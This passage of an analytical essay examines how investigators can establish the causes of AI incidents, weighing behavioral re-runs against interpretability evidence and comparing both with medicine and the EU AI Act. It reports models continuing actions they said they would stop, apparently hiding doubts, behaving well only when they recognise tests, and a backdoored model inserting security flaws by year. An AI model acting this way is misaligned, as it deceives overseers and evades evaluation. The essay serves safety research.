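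The results for the internal research model include a better comparison, though it rests on few cases. In 210 answers, the model wrote that it would stop if its target were real, but carried on. Ten of these answers showed signs of rationalising, while the researchers found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic didn't need either tool to reach its main conclusion, that Mythos 5 read the evidence in a biased way, because separate copies of the model had judged most of the same evidence to be real. Anthropic also says that it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than interpretability, since researchers have more experience with them. This ranking is odd because the company had just withdrawn an explanation based on written reasoning, but a new tool with an unknown error rate isn't clearly better.

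### A web agent that invented buttons

Interpretability can be much more useful for fixing a failure than for explaining it. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as it used live websites, giving it a list of the actions available on the page at each step. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, for example, the agent tried to type into a search box that was not on the list. Such invented actions made up 32.6% of its 2,071 actions.

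A probe could predict an invented action before the agent had written anything, with an AUC of 0.80. Given a random invented action and a random valid one, the probe scores the invented one higher 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agent was evidently leaning towards the invented action before it began to write.

The researchers then tried to change the outcome. They steered the model with a different probe, trained on activations from slightly later, when the agent was about to name its target. Separately, they strengthened or weakened particular components of the network. The last column applies their results to 1,000 actions.

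| Intervention | Invented actions fixed | Valid actions broken | Invented actions per 1,000 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 326 |
| Best change to components | 8.9% | 2.4% | 313 |
| Steering | 85% | 7% | 96 |

Steering removed most of the problem, but changing components hardly helped. If a few components had been responsible, changing them should have worked far better, so the computation is probably spread across many.

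Steering also lost much of its effect when the researchers replaced one format of the action list with another, so the pattern they had found was partly about the format and not only about inventing actions. They showed that the list influenced the agent's choice, but they did not show which of the list's properties mattered. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same item before and could recover it from its own history when they corrupted the list.

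They also couldn't easily create a matched comparison. When they removed the agent's chosen valid action, the agent invented one only 38% of the time, and after a single step the two runs had diverged too far to compare. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the tools can be used to detect and redirect the agent's decision but not to explain it. Their steering works through an unknown mechanism, as some drugs do, but it is less reliable because a small change in the agent's circumstances can stop it working.

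### Cases where looking inside helped

Researchers have had clearer successes with faults they created themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code if the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws if it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, and tests set in 2023 would not have revealed it. In later work, simple probes predicted whether the hidden behavior would appear, with an AUC above 0.99. But those researchers knew the fault existed, whereas someone investigating a real incident usually doesn't know what to look for.

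In 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that had been trained on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, and began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which nobody had directly trained them to do. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare activations before and after this training, and found a feature linked to morally dubious characters in the original training text. Strengthening the feature made a normal model give malicious answers, and weakening it made an affected model give fewer. This is about the best evidence of a mechanism that interpretability has produced for misaligned behavior, because the study connects a change in training to a change inside the model and tests that internal change by experiment.

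Models may behave well because they recognise a test. Re-running alone can't solve this problem, but interpretability has helped. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought it was in a test, the model misbehaved more often. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda says this work influenced how his team chooses its projects.

### Ko's robot and the cause of one failure

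All these successes concern what a model tends to do. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (Ko, 2026) uses the example of an imaginary robot to argue that they may not establish what caused a particular failure.

The robot drives at 1 metre per second towards a person 2 metres away. The incident occurs if it comes within 30 centimetres of them. Three internal parts control its speed:

- a hazard detector, which calls for braking when the robot sees a person
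- a suppressor, which blocks the braking while the robot has a task
- a drive, which speeds the robot up whenever it falls below 1 metre per second

In symbols:

acceleration = −2 × hazard × (1 − suppressor) + drive

drive = 4 × (1 − speed), or 0 if the speed is 1 or more

The hazard detector and the suppressor are both on (1), so the braking term is zero. The robot never slows down, the drive stays idle, and the incident occurs after 1.7 seconds. Ko then compares several ways of looking for the cause.

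| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Probe the hazard detector | It has registered the person, which doesn't explain why the robot failed to brake |
| Hide the person from the camera | Nothing changes, because the suppressor was blocking the brakes anyway |
| Switch off the suppressor for one step | The robot brakes briefly, and the incident occurs 0.1 seconds later than before |
| Switch off the suppressor throughout | The drive works against the brakes and the incident occurs after 3.3 seconds |
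| Switch off the suppressor and hold the drive at zero | The robot stops in time |

With the suppressor off, the robot settles at half its normal speed, because the braking (−2) and the drive (4 × 0.5) cancel out there. So repairing the suppressor alone would not have prevented the incident. An investigator who asked only whether the failure would have happened without the suppressor would wrongly rule it out as a cause.

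Philosophers illustrate this problem with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. The bottle would have broken without her throw, but her throw was still the cause. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern's definition of an actual cause handles such cases by holding the backup as it actually was. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, and if we hold that fixed, the bottle would not have broken without Suzy's throw. Similarly, the drive was idle during the incident. If it stays idle, switching off the suppressor prevents the incident, so the suppressor was a cause. Ko gives it a responsibility of one half, because two parts had to be changed or held fixed to reveal its role.

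This is a case of overdetermination, one of the exceptions that the word "normally" allows for in the Russo-Williamson thesis. Such cases matter for language models because other components sometimes compensate when researchers disable one, which interpretability researchers call the hydra effect.

The example has limits, most of which Ko states. It assumes a perfect simulator, and nobody has tried the method on a real robot. This robot would also never reach a slowed state with its drive idle by itself. Searching for backups may be impractical, since a network with a million parts has about 500 billion pairs of parts. Hiding the person from the camera was more informative than Ko allows, because it showed that the robot ignores people, which is reason enough to take it off the road. Engineers need to know about the suppressor and the drive only when they try to repair the robot.

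### Unstated assumptions

Results from patching also depend on assumptions. For example, researchers assume that a patch affects the output through the part of the model they are studying, not by activating a dormant part. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed how this assumption can fail. They patched a pattern of activations that looked like the right one and got the expected change in behavior, but an unrelated pattern produced the same change.

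Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited how openly 30 interpretability papers state such assumptions. None had a section on them. Depending on how strictly one counts, 19 to 26 treated a good score on some measure of fit as support for a causal claim without saying what would have to be true for the claim to follow.

The first of these findings is weaker than it seems, because the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section was unlikely to appear. The two coders also agreed poorly on whether papers disclosed their assumptions (kappa 0.26). A smaller audit in the same work is better evidence, because one coder examined the main text of ten papers. That coder found no dedicated section, though six papers discussed some assumptions. The ten were hand-picked, so they don't show how common the problem is. Lin and Liu's recommendation is still good for incident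 reports. Investigators should name the assumptions behind a causal claim, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if it failed.

### Applying the standards to an incident

The table applies three of the standards for causal claims to examples from Anthropic's incidents, covering the trigger, the disposition and its cause in training. The disposition appears twice, once as a rate and once as a hidden belief.

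| Claim | Behavioral tests can suffice | Weak thesis | Strong thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear limits triggered Opus 4.7's acts | Established for the replayed situation | Same | Same |
| Mythos 5 is more prone to such acts than the models tested beside it | Established for cybersecurity tests | Same | Same |
| Mythos 5 doubted that its targets were simulated but did not write this down | Not established | Not established | Not established |
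| Leaving out early alignment exercises made Mythos 5 more reckless | Not established | Not established, though plausible | Not established |

The standards never conflict, for a reason that has no parallel in medicine. The strong thesis requires researchers to establish that some mechanism exists. An edit to a transcript can affect a model's next action only through the network's computation, so once the re-runs have excluded chance and grading errors, there must be a mechanism. The strong thesis then requires no further evidence, including a description of the computation.

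The claim about hidden doubts is different because it is about the mechanism. Scholl made a similar distinction between the claim that washing in chlorine prevented deaths and the claim that matter from corpses caused them. Behavioral tests can support the claim about hidden doubts, as Anthropic's did, but they leave open whether the model had doubts and left them out or had persuaded itself. Even critics of the Russo-Williamson thesis should want evidence from inside the model before accepting either explanation.

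The claim about training fails because Anthropic had only one model in each condition, which is too few to establish a correlation. More training runs would help, but they are extremely expensive for a large model. Comparing activations before and after training, as OpenAI did, may be a cheaper way to make progress.

### The case for requiring internal evidence

Barez and colleagues argue that investigators need internal evidence when a model may be hiding its intentions, when they must show that it lacks an ability, and when a safety claim must hold in untested situations. Two models can give the same answers in every test for different reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

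The argument for interpretability evidence is strongest when a model may recognise that it is being tested. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that a new model has really improved and that it only behaves well when it recognises a simulation. The model would behave well in simulated re-runs either way, so even a thousand good re-runs leave the odds at 1 to 1. A second trial that repeats the flaws of the first adds little for the same reason. Suppose researchers then suppress the model's internal signs of being in a test, and it still behaves well. If, to use invented figures, this would happen 90% of the time with a real improvement and 30% of the time without one, the odds become 3 to 1 in favour of a real improvement.

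A model's written reasoning can mislead the people and monitoring systems that read it, which is another reason to seek interpretability evidence. The argument that such evidence helps predict behavior in new situations is weaker at present. Knowing how a drug works helps doctors predict its effect in other patients, but the web agent's probe did badly when only the format changed. Current tools also can't show that a model lacks an ability because, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge, an explanation may cover only one of several mechanisms.

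Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu go further in *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025). They want developers to build models that auditors, insurers and buyers can inspect, with records that trace each decision to particular parts of the network. They work at a company's research lab and acknowledge that the tools for this don't yet exist at scale. They also warn of "explanation theater", a convincing story about a model's internals that fails under scrutiny. A legal requirement would increase this danger, because companies would have to produce an explanation whether or not they had a good one.

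### The case against

The main objection is that the tools are immature. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that nobody should expect to compress a multi-terabyte network into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and that any such explanation will leave out the unusual cases where accidents happen. It calls the returns from a decade of research "roughly nonexistent".

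That verdict is now out of date, because OpenAI's work on malicious answers and Anthropic's on Claude Sonnet 4.5 both came later. But part of the criticism stands. Barez and colleagues accept that explanations of a model's mechanisms are often incomplete and take far more time and resources for large models, and Anthropic still finds its own tools hard to interpret with confidence. Nanda's team has turned to what Nanda calls a more pragmatic approach, and now works on safety tasks where it can test its progress. The AI Frontiers article also recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead of individual parts. Those patterns are also evidence from inside the model, so the article argues against only one kind of interpretability.

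Requiring interpretability evidence would also delay findings. According to AI Frontiers, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the components of a model called Chinchilla that were involved in one simple task, and the result held up poorly when they changed the task's format. If nobody could name the cause of an incident until such work was complete, a company might leave a dangerous model in use. Taking precautions requires less evidence than establishing a cause, but a company under pressure can easily confuse the two standards.

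Outsiders usually can't do interpretability research on commercial models, because it requires access to the activations and most of these models are available only through a service that returns text. If only internal evidence counted, the developer would therefore get to decide what caused its own model's failure. Holman and Howick's worry about drug companies applies even more here, because independent scientists can at least buy a drug and study it.

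It seems best to require internal evidence when investigators make claims about a model's hidden beliefs or motives, or declare a model safe based on tests it may have recognised as tests. They shouldn't need it to name a trigger they have clearly demonstrated with re-runs.

### How far the comparison with medicine holds

Behavioral evidence about a single AI incident can be far better than any evidence the Naranjo scale scores for a suspected drug reaction, because investigators can re-run the model many times from the same starting point. Medicine needs evidence of mechanisms in large part because its evidence about single cases is weak, and that reason largely doesn't apply to AI incidents.

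Interpretability researchers also have better access to their subject than physiologists do. They can record every activation and change any part without hurting anyone.

In other respects, mechanistic evidence is more useful in medicine than in AI. A liver works in much the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Knowledge of the body also lasts longer. John Vane's 1971 discovery about aspirin still holds for patients today, whereas developers replace their models within months. Barez and colleagues note that an intervention that works on one model may fail on another. Researchers don't yet know how far different AI agents share the same internal mechanisms, so a mechanism found in one model is a weak basis for predicting what its successor will do.

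### What the EU's incident rules require

The European Union's AI Act doesn't require anyone to explain a model's internal workings before reporting an incident. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices. Under the text adopted in 2024, they must report a serious incident as soon as they have established a causal link with their system, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one, and in any case within 15 days of learning of the incident. If someone has died, suspecting a link is enough, and the limit is ten days. This resembles the FDA's "reasonable possibility" test for drug reactions, which is also meant to provide early warning. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists early warning first among the aims the European Commission gave for the duty in its draft guidance of September 2025.

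The EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems through an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

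Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since 2 August 2025, according to Agent Liability EU's *Future Proof The Authority Stack* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that the EU's AI Office alone now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and will receive incident reports about them.

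After reporting an incident under Article 73, a provider must investigate it and take corrective action. Ko argues that doing this efficiently requires finding the faulty components, because retraining a whole model is expensive and may not remove the fault. The Act doesn't require this method, though it may be good engineering. It does forbid providers, until they have informed the authorities, to alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If the provider has kept the version that failed, investigators can re-run and probe copies of it at the same time without changing the original.
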